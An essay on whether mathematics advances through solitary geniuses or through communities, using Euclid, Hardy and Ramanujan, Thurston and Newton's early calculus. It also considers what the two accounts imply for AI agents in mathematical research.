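# Lone Genius and Collaboration in the History of Mathematics, and What They Imply for AI in Research

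## How a mathematical result gets made, and what counts as working alone

A theorem is a statement that somebody has proved. A proof starts from things mathematicians already accept and shows, step by step, that the statement holds in every case it covers. Checking many examples is not enough, because the next one might fail. A statement that mathematicians believe but nobody has proved is a conjecture.

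Popular histories credit some of the best-known results to one person working alone, such as the calculus to Isaac Newton, Fermat's Last Theorem to Andrew Wiles, who worked on it for years in near secrecy, and the Poincaré conjecture to Grigori Perelman. On the individualist account, such cases are typical of what matters in mathematics, and a few exceptional people take the decisive steps. On the communal account, mathematics advances mainly through shared tools, discussion, checking and explanation. It is hard to choose between these accounts by looking at a famous theorem, because making a result takes several kinds of work, and a person can do one kind alone while relying on hundreds of other people for the rest.

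### From a question to something others use

Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek textbook of about 300 BC, contains a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide, such as 7 or 11. In modern terms, the proof starts with any finite list of primes, say 2, 3 and 5. Multiplying them together and adding 1 gives 31. Dividing 31 by 2, 3 or 5 leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides it. But every whole number above 1 is divisible by some prime, so there must be a prime missing from the list, in this case 31 itself. The same argument works for any finite list, so no finite list contains all the primes.

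Mathematicians divide the making of such a result into different stages. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a loop of six stages: discovery of a conjecture, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Terence Tao, 2026) starts from an open problem and follows it through proof, verification, exposition, acceptance by other mathematicians and "canonicalization", the slow absorption of a result into the textbooks. Neither list includes the tools a mathematician inherits before starting, which matter a good deal in deciding who worked alone.

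A mathematical result starts with someone asking a question. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston complained that the popular picture of the subject, in which people start from definitions and axioms and search for proofs, leaves out where the questions come from. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), who test AI systems on unpublished research problems in *First Proof Second Batch*, rank discovering good conjectures and definitions at least as high as finding proofs. This stage can be very individual. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) give the example of a seventeen-page handwritten letter from Robert Langlands to André Weil, which began a research program that has since filled thousands of pages. Nobody knows who first asked whether there are infinitely many primes, and the wording has changed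 since Euclid. The Greeks did not use our notion of infinity, and in the translation at Clark University Euclid's claim is that "prime numbers are more than any assigned multitude of prime numbers."

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes depends on other results. One is that every whole number above 1 has a prime that divides it, which Euclid had proved two books earlier. *Euclid's theorem on the infinitude of primes* (Meštrović, 2012) points out that he also relied on a fact he never stated, that a number which divides two others also divides their difference. It is unclear how much of this was Euclid's own work. *Euclid of Alexandria* (University of St Andrews) quotes Proclus, a philosopher writing some 750 years later, who reported that Euclid arranged many of Eudoxus's theorems and perfected many of Theaetetus's.

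A modern student inherits tools in a similar way, often by word of mouth. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Thurston learned from seminars and other students which theorems everybody in a field accepted and could quote without proof. He also learned that some published theorems were generally known to be false. Mathematicians sometimes cite the literature without checking the proofs themselves, and Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) class this as knowledge by testimony.

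The key idea in the example is to multiply and add one. It takes a line to write down, and one person can have it in a moment. People usually mean this stage when they speak of genius, and it gets most of the credit. Priority, the credit for proving a result first, usually goes to the person or few people who finished the proof and is seldom shared among everyone who made it possible. With the primes, nobody can say whether it has gone to the right person. Weil, whom Meštrović quotes, saw no compelling reason to attribute the proof to Euclid. The *Elements* certainly circulated so widely that it displaced all earlier texts.

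An idea still has to be turned into a written proof, and what counts as a proof changes over time. Euclid argued with just three primes, A, B and C, and left his readers to see that the same argument works for any number of primes. That style would be unacceptable today, according to *Euclid's Proof of the Infinitude of Primes (c. 300 BC)*, although he plainly understood the general case and lacked only the notation for it. A modern author writes p₁, p₂, …, pᵣ for any list of primes, but still leaves out steps on purpose because a proof with every detail would be too long to follow.

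Formal proofs spell out steps that ordinary proofs omit and human readers supply without noticing. A formal proof is written in a language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematicians and AI systems wrote most of the formal proofs of 2025 and 2026 in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB, 2024) translated a textbook version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes into Lean, sentence by sentence. The remark that the new number, the product of the primes plus 1, has a prime divisor needed extra lines, because the number 1 has no prime divisor. To rule out 1, the translation has to prove that the product of the primes is not 0, which requires proving that none of the primes is 0. At the end it also needs the fact that no prime divides 1.

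### Checking, digestion and reuse

Next, somebody other than the author has to check the proof. In Euclid's proof, the product plus one isn't always prime, though a careless reader may think it is. Notes at the University of Cambridge give the example 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509. Euclid's proof still works because neither 59 nor 509 is on the list, but a paper that assumed the product plus one is always prime would be wrong.

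A journal editor sends a submitted paper to another specialist, the referee, who volunteers the time to report on whether it looks correct and worth publishing. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people who run mathematics journals, nearly all of them editors. They said that most papers get one referee, who spends eight to ten hours on average, though some papers take weeks. The referee looks for the few places where the argument could break instead of reading line by line, and the author remains responsible for errors. Geist and colleagues surveyed 13 editors, and only half of them expected a referee to check every detail. Top journals ask senior experts for a quick opinion on a paper's importance before anybody checks whether it is correct, according to Greiffenhagen's *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*. His interviewees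 accepted that mistakes get through, but trusted that errors in important papers would come out later, when other mathematicians used the results.

Referees could not fully certify Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, because it depended on so much computation. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) recounts how a large team then wrote a complete formal proof. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does nothing but check proofs, so mistakes in the automation that helps people write proofs cannot let a bad one through, according to Lean's reference manual. People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. For example, in ZIB's version of one theorem, for any finite set of primes there is a prime outside it, while in the corresponding theorem in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, for every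 number there is a larger prime. These are easy to recognize as equivalent, but the comparison takes work for harder theorems.

Digestion is the work of checking, explaining, simplifying and connecting a proof until others can use it. Tao describes its late stages as giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof." Mathematicians have been doing this for centuries with Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Meštrović collected 183 proofs, 44 of them for primes in special sequences. In 1730, Christian Goldbach used an infinite sequence of numbers, no two of which share a prime factor, so each has a prime factor that none of the others has. Leonhard Euler showed that 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … grows past every bound, which a finite sum cannot do. Unlike Euclid's method, Euler's also gives information about how densely the primes are distributed, and it led to Dirichlet's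 theorem, which implies that sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, … contain infinitely many primes. The short proof on Lean's website uses n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, instead of Euclid's product of primes plus 1. Meštrović traces that variant to Charles Hermite.

Thurston's work shows that a field can decline when mathematicians struggle to absorb its results. As a young man he proved a string of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and wrote them up for readers who already shared his background. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field, and it emptied. He thought good questions remained, and he blamed the decline on papers that few people could learn from and a system of credit that gave newcomers little reason to enter an area where he seemed to be solving all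 the open problems.

It can take a very long time for a result to be reused. Euclid never uses the theorem on primes again in the *Elements*. Later mathematicians adapted his argument to polynomials and also drew new problems from it. One concerns a sequence that starts with 2, where each new term is the smallest prime factor of one more than the product of all the earlier terms. The sequence begins 2, 3, 7, 43, 13, 53, 5, and Daniel Shanks conjectured that it contains every prime. Andrew Booker proved in 2013 that if each new term is the largest prime factor instead, the sequence misses infinitely many primes. In this case, the last step in Liu's loop led back to the first.

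### Three things that "alone" can mean

Someone who says that a mathematician worked alone may mean that the mathematician had no co-authors, discussed the work with nobody while doing it, or did not rely on other people's results. One of these can easily be true without the others.

The absence of co-authors says little about how much help a mathematician had. Liu's notes have one author, who thanks forty people by name. A long list is expected in a survey like this one, but a theorem by one author can also owe a great deal to colleagues. Working without conversation is a separate claim about how a mathematician spent months or years, and outsiders usually have only the mathematician's word for it. Someone who worked this way may still have used other people's theorems every day.

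Hardly any mathematicians, Euclid included, have worked without depending on others' results. Hadari and Koberda describe the definitions, theorems and proofs in any paper as resting on the work of thousands of earlier mathematicians. If "alone" required this independence, the lone genius would be a myth by definition and there would be nothing left to investigate. A more useful term is "solitary breakthrough", meaning a major result whose decisive ideas came from one person working largely without collaborators, however much that person drew on earlier work.

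Thurston's later career is a good test case because he described it in some detail. After foliations he turned to three-dimensional spaces and conjectured that all of them have a certain kind of geometric structure. A few years later he proved this for a large class of them, the Haken manifolds. His idea is as good a candidate as any for one reached alone, since no group of mathematicians was heading that way and it went against thirty years of work in topology. He had also taught himself much of the subject and thought in his own mental models, which other people found foreign.

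But he drew on existing theories, and he lists ten that fed into the work, from dynamical systems to hyperbolic geometry. He also needed others to digest the result. At first, he writes, the background needed to follow the proof was "in my head, not in the mathematical community." So he wrote notes for a graduate course and eventually mailed them every couple of months to about 1,200 people. Some reported that their seminar had spent three weeks on a single section. At a workshop in 1980, he found that parts of the proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, while for other parts it was the reverse. The theory has thrived since, which he attributed to focusing on teaching the way of thinking and leaving theorems for others to prove.

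This is one man's recollection, in an essay that argues for the communal account. He wrote the essay in response to an article by the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience, but agreed that mathematics is a team effort and that people who propose ideas must share the credit.

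### Individuals, communities and agents

Some stages of a result clearly depend on the community. Inheritance requires predecessors, and digestion and reuse require other people. Tao adds that authors can encourage acceptance by writing well but cannot bring it about themselves. The disagreement is about choosing the problem and finding the key idea. One person can clearly be enough for these stages, but it is unclear how often only one person was responsible, and whether somebody else would have done the same soon afterward.

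Whether mathematics is done alone or together now matters in practice for the design of AI agents. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, using tools, sometimes alongside many copies. Liu describes an agent as a model plus a "harness". The model writes text, and whenever the text contains a request for, say, a literature search, the harness runs the search and adds the result to what the model reads next. Liu and his collaborators have built agents on both the solitary and the communal pattern. In Rethlas, one agent writes a proof and another, starting fresh, referees it, and they repeat this until the referee finds no errors or gaps. Danus imitates a research group, with many agents sharing a record of verified facts. Liu hopes that ten people with an IQ of 140, organized well, can match one person with an IQ of 400, but he offers this as a design principle and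 has no measurements to support it.

Both systems aim at problem solving and verification, the most visible stages. If mathematics has been limited by how few people have key ideas, agents that supply such ideas should speed up the whole subject. If it has been limited by how fast a community can absorb results, most of the gain will be delayed. Tao expects backlogs at every later stage, with proofs arriving faster than mathematicians can verify them and verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude produced in November 2026 runs to some seventeen million lines of Lean. Certifying it took a day, and Hadari and Koberda consider working out which of its ideas matter a separate task. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) predicts that mathematicians will divide the labor,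 with some proposing results, some directing AI assistants to prove them and some interpreting the proofs.

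## Two accounts of how mathematics advances

Prominent mathematicians have defended both accounts. G. H. Hardy, a leading number theorist of the early twentieth century, wrote the most famous statement of the individualist account, and Thurston's essay is probably the best case for the communal one. Hardy and Thurston had different ideas of what progress is, so the dispute is harder to settle than it looks.

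### The case for exceptional people

The English scientist Francis Galton tried to measure differences in people's ability. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he argued that people inherit mental ability in the same way as bodily features, and that a high reputation is a fairly accurate test of that ability. If so, famous mathematicians are famous because they could do what others could not. In a preface of 1892, Galton regretted using the word "genius" in his title and explained that he had only meant an exceptionally high, inborn ability.

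For mathematics, Galton used the examination marks of candidates for honours at Cambridge, who were ranked in order of merit. He combined two years of results, in which 157 of 200 candidates scored under 2,000 out of a possible 17,000 marks and the best scored 7,634. In another year the top candidate, or "senior wrangler", had 9,422 marks and the last had 309. Experienced examiners told him that marks were proportional to mathematical power, except at the top, where they were too low. He concluded that the best candidates had more than thirty times the ability of the last and could manage problems more than thirty times as difficult. The last candidate on the list had still beaten some 300 students who took no honours, and Galton reckoned that a hundred of those could not have won honours however hard they worked.

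The marks do show large differences in how people performed in a timed examination, where, as Galton complained, candidates spent much of their time on the physical work of writing. But he had only the examiners' word that twice the marks meant twice the ability, and the marks cannot show whether the differences were inborn or came from schooling. His biographer Karl Pearson pointed out in *Early Anthropological Researches* that Galton's wider conclusion about enormous differences between people depended on assuming a bell-shaped distribution of intelligence, though Pearson thought it broadly right. Mathematicians also fit Galton's ideas about inheritance poorly. He had expected them to have many eminent relatives, which was true of the Bernoullis but not of Pascal, Laplace or Gauss. He still proposed selective marriages to breed more gifted people, an idea that later had a terrible history.

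Individualists can still cite Galton's evidence that the ability to solve problems seems very unequal, and later counts of mathematicians' publications find that a few people produce much of the output. But individualists must also argue that thirty ordinary people may be unable to solve a problem that calls for somebody thirty times as able. Liu's hope for well-organized groups depends on the opposite assumption. We can't use Galton's marks to decide between the two views, because his candidates all worked alone.

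Hardy (1940), in *A Mathematician's Apology*, held that a mathematician's function is to prove new theorems, and that exposition is "work for second-rate minds." He thought that perhaps five or ten percent of people can do something rather well and a tiny minority can do something really well, and that anyone with real talent should sacrifice almost anything to develop it. He argued that mathematics has clearer standards than any other subject, so the mathematicians people remember almost always deserve it. He allowed some exceptions, such as Farey, who is remembered for a theorem that he failed to understand and that Haros had proved perfectly fourteen years earlier.

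Hardy also called mathematics "a young man's game" and knew of no major advance begun by a man past fifty. Some of his evidence is poor, because Galois, Abel, Ramanujan and Riemann, whom he listed, all died at forty or younger. Their lives show that people can do great work young, but not that they would have stopped doing it later. Alan Cain's notes in Hardy and Cain (2019), *An Annotated Mathematician's Apology*, cite two statistical studies that found no fall in mathematicians' productivity with age. But those studies counted publications and citations, so Hardy could still be right about the greatest advances.

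Hardy linked all his best work after 1911 to his collaborations with J. E. Littlewood and Srinivasa Ramanujan, and said he owed it to them that he was at his best a little past forty. This is consistent with his view, which is about who can do the important work, not whether they do it alone. But it makes the *Apology* weaker support for the idea of the solitary breakthrough than people who quote it tend to assume.

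### What Ramanujan found and what Hardy added

Ramanujan is the usual example of a mathematician who needed nobody. When he wrote to Hardy in January 1913, he was a clerk in the accounts department of the Madras Port Trust, earning £20 a year. He had lost his college scholarship and failed his examinations. His main source was Carr's *Synopsis of Pure Mathematics*, a coaching book that listed about 6,000 theorems with very little proof. He had spent years filling notebooks with his own results.

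Hardy described what the letters contained, and what they lacked, in his obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921). One of Ramanujan's formulas implies that about 0.764 × B/√(log B) of the numbers up to a large number B are squares or sums of two squares (1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10, 13 and so on). The German mathematician Edmund Landau had obtained this in 1908, but Ramanujan had never seen a French or German book. He had found for himself the main terms in many of the most famous problems about the distribution of numbers. Hardy thought no mathematician in the world could match him in handling continued fractions (fractions nested inside fractions without end), at least on the formal side.

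Ramanujan also made serious mistakes. His formulas for sums of two squares and for counting primes had the right main terms but much larger errors than he believed. The error in counting primes depends on where the zeta function equals zero, which is mostly at complex numbers, those involving the square root of −1. Ramanujan barely knew the theory of functions of complex numbers. Hardy wrote that his work on primes was what the theory might be if the zeta function had no complex zeros. Hardy also thought this failure might be more wonderful than any of the triumphs, because it was marvellous that somebody so isolated had even thought of the problems.

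Other people had supported Ramanujan before Hardy did. R. Ramachandra Rao, a district official, paid his expenses in Madras for a time, and the head of the Meteorological Department helped him get a research scholarship. None of them could follow the mathematics properly. E. H. Neville, the Cambridge mathematician who brought Ramanujan to England in 1914, recalled in *From Obscurity to Fame* that Hardy's prompt reply had ended Ramanujan's "intellectual solitude."

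Hardy was afraid that a systematic course would destroy Ramanujan's confidence, so he taught him selected parts of modern mathematics. After a few years, Ramanujan could tell whether he had proved a theorem. Hardy completely rewrote the earlier papers for publication but claimed no share in their results. Five of the 21 papers that Ramanujan published in Europe were joint work with Hardy. The seven that Hardy considered most remarkable are all by Ramanujan alone, but Hardy was deliberately picking out Ramanujan's most independent work.

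The study of partitions includes both kinds of work. The number 4 has five partitions, or ways to write it as a sum: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. Ramanujan studied numerical examples and noticed that the numbers of partitions of 4, 9, 14, 19 and so on (5, 30, 135, 490, …) are all multiples of 5. He then found a formula that explains this pattern, and Hardy chose it as the finest of all Ramanujan's formulas. By contrast, the two men worked out together how fast the number of partitions grows. They started from a false statement in one of Ramanujan's letters, which Hardy later called one of the most fruitful Ramanujan ever made.

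So Ramanujan shows that a person with hardly any training and no expert colleagues can find deep results. It is less clear that those results were beyond everyone else. Hardy later estimated that about two-thirds of the best work Ramanujan did in India was rediscovery, though the original discoveries had taken some of the best mathematicians in Europe. Hardy did credit him with "profound and invincible originality" in what was new.

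Ramanujan also lost a good deal by working alone. Hardy believed that he would have made more discoveries, and more important ones, with a little training in his youth. In his obituary of Ramanujan, Hardy added that a trained Ramanujan would have been more of a European professor, and that the loss might have been greater than the gain. He later withdrew this as "ridiculous sentimentalism" and wrote that £60 a year for five years, with occasional contact with someone knowledgeable, would have been enough. He also didn't think Ramanujan's mind worked in some special way. Ramanujan and the mathematician Major Percy MacMahon separately calculated a table of partitions, and MacMahon was slightly quicker and more accurate.

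### Steps that nobody else could take

In its strongest form, the individualist account claims that, at certain moments, only one living person could take the next step. The usual evidence is a famous problem that many able people, all with access to the same literature, fail to solve for decades before one person succeeds. The simplest explanation is that this person had something the rest lacked.

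Noah Smith, an economics writer, made a case of this kind in *The end of the age of heroes*, published on Noahpinion in August 2026, just after OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten major open problems. He grants that science is mostly collective, with nearly everyone adding a little to a common pool. He thinks mathematical theory was different because it almost always had a "nub of hard work" that belonged to one person, and he names Newton, Wiles and Perelman as examples. He argues that a society can pass on an idea only if one person can explain it to another, so every idea has to be simple enough for a single mind to grasp. From this he infers that a single mind also had to conceive it first, and that only a few people could conceive ideas at the limit of human thought.

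This inference has a gap, because an idea that fits in one head may occur to several people, or somebody may assemble it from parts that different people had. Smith concedes in a footnote that society can handle ideas too complex for any one person, as long as they break down into pieces that one person can understand.

The long wait for a solution is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the necessary tools have existed for only ten years, the relevant wait is ten years, however old the problem is. Sometimes two people make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which historians call a multiple. When this happens, neither discoverer was indispensable. The sociologist Robert Merton thought multiples were the normal pattern in science.

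Einstein's and Newton's conversations with other people while working on their ideas don't by themselves show that the lone genius is a myth, though critics often argue that they do. Defenders can fairly reply that a friend who listens and asks good questions may not have contributed much. The critic has to show that the conversation supplied something the solver couldn't easily have done without.

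### The case for a community

Thurston asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He rejects the more obvious question, "How do mathematicians prove theorems?", because he thinks it assumes that mathematicians have a uniform and firmly established practice of proof, and that progress consists of proving theorems.

Thurston's evidence is how people react when they get answers without understanding. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof reflected a desire to know why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about it. He saw the same thing in beginners with computers, who print out the first 10,000 primes and find that they didn't really want them. The four-color controversy can be read differently,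 since some mathematicians did worry about a proof that nobody could check by hand.

Each person has to develop an understanding of mathematics anew, and people can understand the same idea in many ways. For example, students can think of the derivative, which measures how fast a quantity changes, as the slope of a tangent line, the speed at an instant, a set of rules for manipulating symbols, or what a curve looks like under an increasingly powerful microscope. Thurston lists seven such ideas and then skips to number 37, which most people can't understand, to show that the list never has to stop. He remembered working hard to absorb each one and reconcile it with the others. Most of the differences between these ideas disappear when someone translates them into a formal definition.

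This is why he considered conversation so important. Within a subfield, one mathematician can often explain a significant new proof to another in minutes, using gestures and drawings. A lecture on the same proof takes an hour, and experts need hours or days to read it in a 15- or 20-page paper. People from other subfields may get nothing from the lecture.

Thurston argues that even someone who cares only about theorems should value the mathematical community, which he compares to a soccer team. One or two players score the goals, but nobody thinks the others wasted their efforts. A group of mathematicians often advances with a shared set of ideas, and one person or another will almost inevitably prove the theorems in its path. A few people are more likely to prove them, but they are able to because of the group's work. His own conjecture about three-dimensional spaces doesn't fit this description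 well, since no group was heading toward it.

He had also noticed that when someone from the middle of the pack proves an important theorem, they usually become much more productive. He attributes this to greater confidence, more attention from other people, and the new way of thinking that came with the theorem. If he is right, part of what looks like rare ability comes from recognition. Galton treated reputation as a test of ability, so his method could not detect this effect.

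### Two fields that Thurston changed

Thurston's first subject was foliations, the field that mathematicians left after his early successes. He worked out exactly which manifolds (spaces that look flat close up, like the surface of the Earth) can have a foliation. He proved other major theorems faster than he could write them up, and people told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

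At that time, Thurston writes, he assumed that mathematicians wanted answers, in the form of powerful theorems they could apply to further questions. His papers supplied these, along with cryptic remarks about such things as the "helical wobble" of a foliation, which mystified most readers. He later decided that people had also wanted to understand the subject for themselves. By the 1990s he thought few mathematicians knew anything close to what had been known about the subject when he worked on it, and that neighboring fields had suffered too.

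In his work on three-dimensional spaces, Thurston put teaching ahead of publishing theorems. Other mathematicians found new proofs of his main theorem, which led to further mathematics. He published the substantial parts of his own proof but got almost no response, because mathematicians had already accepted the theorem, partly because they trusted him and the experts he had talked to. He concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how he thought. He was glad that he had neither kept his discoveries to himself, as he might have done in the hope of proving the Poincaré conjecture, nor published a theory so hard to learn that nobody would carry it on.

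These two episodes can't prove that explaining made the difference. The subjects were different, and Thurston already had a reputation when he turned to three-dimensional spaces. Explaining also had a drawback, since he regretted publishing too little. But he proved remarkable theorems in both fields, and only one of the fields thrived, which is a real problem for Hardy's view that exposition is second-rate work. It is much less of a problem for the narrower claim that the decisive ideas came from one man, because to a large extent they did.

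### Does one have to be a genius?

In *Does One Have to be a Genius to Do Maths?*, Tao (2007) answers no, and calls the image of a loner who ignores the literature and solves a great problem by sheer inspiration "wildly inaccurate", at least for modern mathematics. He writes that Wiles and Perelman also built on earlier work by many good mathematicians, though their own steps could be difficult and unexpected.

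He also borrows the idea of comparative advantage from economics. Even if the best mathematicians were better than everyone else at everything, there would still be far more interesting problems than they have time for, so other people could add something by working on the rest. Sometimes their particular mix of tools also lets them find what stronger mathematicians have overlooked. Galton and Hardy could accept nearly all of this and still think that only a genius could have taken certain steps.

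Tao wrote the essay as advice for graduate students, and much of it is about the harm that belief in genius can do. He says it makes some people obsess over famous problems, makes others too uncritical of their own work, and discourages others until they leave. People who defend the lone genius worry that students who keep hearing that good ideas come only from teams may stop thinking hard on their own and spend their time on networking and safe papers. There would then be fewer lone geniuses. Both effects are plausible, and it would take a survey or an experiment to find out which is larger.

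In 2010, someone raised a similar worry with Thurston on the website MathOverflow. The questioner thought that people like Gauss and Euler create mathematics, and wondered whether someone without special talent could be more than cannon fodder. Thurston answered that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "Not theorems, by themselves." He added that understanding decays, because experts die or move on and old texts become harder to read. If so, preserving what mathematicians already know takes continual work that no single genius can do for them.

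### Where the accounts part

Everyone here agrees that mathematicians build on the work of others. Smith says so of all great discoverers, and Hardy wrote that he first learned what mathematics really meant from a French textbook, Jordan's *Cours d'analyse*. They also agree that some people are much better at mathematics than others. So it settles little to show that a famous solver used other people's theorems, or that he was exceptionally clever. Four disagreements remain:

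- How much did the solitary solvers do alone? Individualists think the decisive ideas were theirs, even if they read papers and talked to friends. On the communal account, other people's help is often larger than the legend suggests, and some of it went into the decisive ideas. Letters, drafts and acknowledgments can help to settle this case by case.
- Would others have got there? Individualists think some results could have waited decades for another discoverer. Thurston expected somebody to prove most of the theorems that lie in a group's path. Multiples and near misses are the obvious evidence, and rediscoveries like Ramanujan's count too.
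- What do more people add? If the hardest problems need rare ability, then adding ordinary researchers helps little with those problems. Tao and Thurston think that more people bring different tools, cover more ground and keep ideas alive, which sometimes helps with the hard problems as well.
- Is an unread proof progress? Hardy valued permanence, and a theorem stays true whether or not anybody reads it. Thurston thought that theorems are wasted if nobody else learns them. Evidence can't fully settle this, because it depends on what mathematics is for. Someone can also be an individualist about ideas and side with Thurston here, as Noahpinion does in expecting people to care less about what AI discovers than about whether some human understands it.

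The accounts lead to different forecasts about AI. In Smith's version of the individualist account, AI removes a limit on discovery that a few exceptional minds used to ease, so discovery will speed up and mathematics will no longer need such people. The mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026) takes the communal view in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, arguing that machines will make theorems very easy to produce while human understanding stays scarce, so progress will still depend on people who check, explain and teach.

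## Newton and the calculus

Isaac Newton is the oldest of the usual examples of a solitary breakthrough. In the popular story, plague closed Cambridge in 1665 and Newton, aged 22, went home to his mother's farm at Woolsthorpe in Lincolnshire. There, with nobody to talk to, he worked out the theory of gravity and the calculus, a method for finding how fast a quantity changes and for recovering the quantity from its rate of change. Brain Pickings' *Standing on the Shoulders of Solitude* (2020), a typical version published during the first Covid-19 lockdowns, says that Newton invented the calculus because he needed it to compute the force that keeps the Moon in its orbit.

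Much of this story comes from Newton himself. In old age he listed what he had discovered in 1665 and 1666, sometimes month by month, and added that he was then "in the prime of my age for invention" (reprinted in the Grub Street Project's *Isaac Newton*). Whiteside (1991), in *The Prehistory of the 'Principia' from 1664 to 1686*, traced the passage to a draft letter of August 1718, in which Newton had crossed it out. The letter was to Pierre des Maizeaux, who was editing letters from Newton's dispute with Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz over who had invented the calculus. Newton therefore wrote the best-known evidence for the plague-year story in his seventies, while arguing that he had invented the calculus first.

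Newton kept most of his papers and dated many of them, so historians can check his claims. Whiteside, who edited the mathematical papers, found that the list does not entirely agree with them.

### What Newton had read

Newton entered Trinity College in 1661 and seems to have had no contact with higher mathematics until 1664, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Sir Isaac Newton* (2008). In 1699 he used his student accounts to work out roughly when he had read what, and *Sir Isaac Newton's Note-Book, 1661–65* (1948) prints his note. By the middle of 1664 he had read René Descartes's *Géométrie* and an algebra textbook by William Oughtred. Shortly before Christmas he bought his own copy of Descartes and a collection by the Dutch mathematician Frans van Schooten, and borrowed the works of John Wallis, the professor of geometry at Oxford. He also took notes on François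 Viète, a French pioneer of algebra.

The books Newton studied were close to the best he could have chosen. Descartes had shown how to describe a curve with an equation, which turns questions about the curve's shape into algebra. Van Schooten's Latin edition of Descartes added work by several younger mathematicians, including Johann Hudde. Wallis's *Arithmetica infinitorum* found areas by treating a figure as made of infinitely thin slices.

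Newton taught himself most of this, but he had some guidance. His Victorian biographer, David Brewster, said that Newton had no friendly advice, which the 1948 article dismisses as nonsense. Books were available in Cambridge, and people encouraged him to read them. Isaac Barrow, the professor of mathematics, was lecturing on curves as the paths of moving points, and Newton later wrote that this "might put me upon taking these things into consideration." Cambridge Digital Library's *MS ADD 04000*, a description of one of Newton's notebooks, says the lectures most likely helped to inspire his work on curves, while the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography says people often exaggerate Barrow's influence. Neither mentions anyone who worked on the problems with Newton.

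### Filling in Wallis's table

Newton's first major discovery started from a table in Wallis's book, and here it is fairly easy to separate what he inherited from what he added. Wallis wanted the area of a circle. The upper half of a circle of radius 1 has the equation y = √(1 − x²), which is the same as (1 − x²) to the power ½. Wallis couldn't find the area under that curve directly, but he could do it for whole powers of (1 − x²). In modern notation, the areas between 0 and x are:

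| Curve | Area from 0 to x |
|---|---|
| (1 − x²)⁰ | x |
| (1 − x²)¹ | x − x³/3 |
| (1 − x²)² | x − 2x³/3 + x⁵/5 |
| (1 − x²)³ | x − 3x³/3 + 3x⁵/5 − x⁷/7 |

Wallis always measured the area up to x = 1, so he had a list of numbers: 1, 2/3, 8/15, 16/35 and so on. The quarter circle corresponds to the power ½, which lies between 0 and 1, so its area had to lie between 1 and 2/3. He tried to work out its value from the pattern.

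Newton let the end point x vary, as in the table above. This looks like a small change, but it keeps the powers of x apart, and each column then has a pattern of its own. The multipliers of x³/3 are 0, 1, 2, 3, so halfway between the first two rows the multiplier should be ½. The multipliers of x⁵/5 are 0, 0, 1, 3, which the formula n(n − 1)/2 produces when n is the power. Putting n = ½ gives −1/8. For x⁷/7 the formula is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, which gives 1/16. With the alternating signs of the table, the area under the circle is

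x − x³/6 − x⁵/40 − x⁷/112 − …

and the series never ends. Newton's own rule, which Hollings reproduces in lecture slides at Oxford, was that each number plus the one above it equals the number one whole power further on. He required this to hold for the half powers as well.

The series is easy to test at x = ½. The first term gives 0.5, two terms give 0.47917, three give 0.47839 and four give 0.47832. The region consists of a 30-degree slice of the circle, with area π/12, and a right-angled triangle with area √3/8, so the true value is 0.47831. Setting π/12 + √3/8 equal to the four-term sum and solving for π gives 3.1417.

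Newton had guessed, without proof, that a pattern for whole numbers continues between them, and he then checked the guess in other ways. The series for the curve itself is 1 − x²/2 − x⁴/8 − x⁶/16 − …, and multiplying it by itself gives 1 − x², as it should. The method, now called the binomial theorem, works for any power. In another set of Oxford slides, Stenhouse shows the table for powers of (1 + x) with an extra column for the power −1. That column gives the area under a hyperbola, which is a logarithm.

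Wallis contributed the table and the idea of filling its gaps, and Newton added the variable end point and everything that followed from it. Many others had read Wallis's book in the nine years since it appeared, but Newton reached his result only a few months after opening it, so it is hard to see how he could have done so without Wallis.

### Before and after the plague

Newton dated his notes on Wallis to the winter of 1664–65, when he was still in Cambridge. In September 1664, in notes on Descartes, he had first used a tiny quantity, written *o*, which he developed into general rules for finding slopes. In late drafts transcribed by The Newton Project, he says that before he left Cambridge he also had a way to measure the curvature of a curve and a method, similar to those of Hudde, James Gregory and René de Sluse, for drawing tangents. A tangent is the straight line that touches a curve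 at a point and shows its direction there.

Newton left Cambridge in the summer of 1665. In Lincolnshire, at Boothby rather than Woolsthorpe, he used his series to compute an area under a hyperbola to 52 figures. More importantly, he put his rules for slopes on a new basis by thinking of quantities as flowing in time, each with its own speed. He set this out, with examples and a demonstration, in a paper dated 13 November 1665. He went back to Cambridge for a while in the spring of 1666. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography suggests that he wrote up his discoveries there, where he had libraries, and polished them after returning to Lincolnshire.

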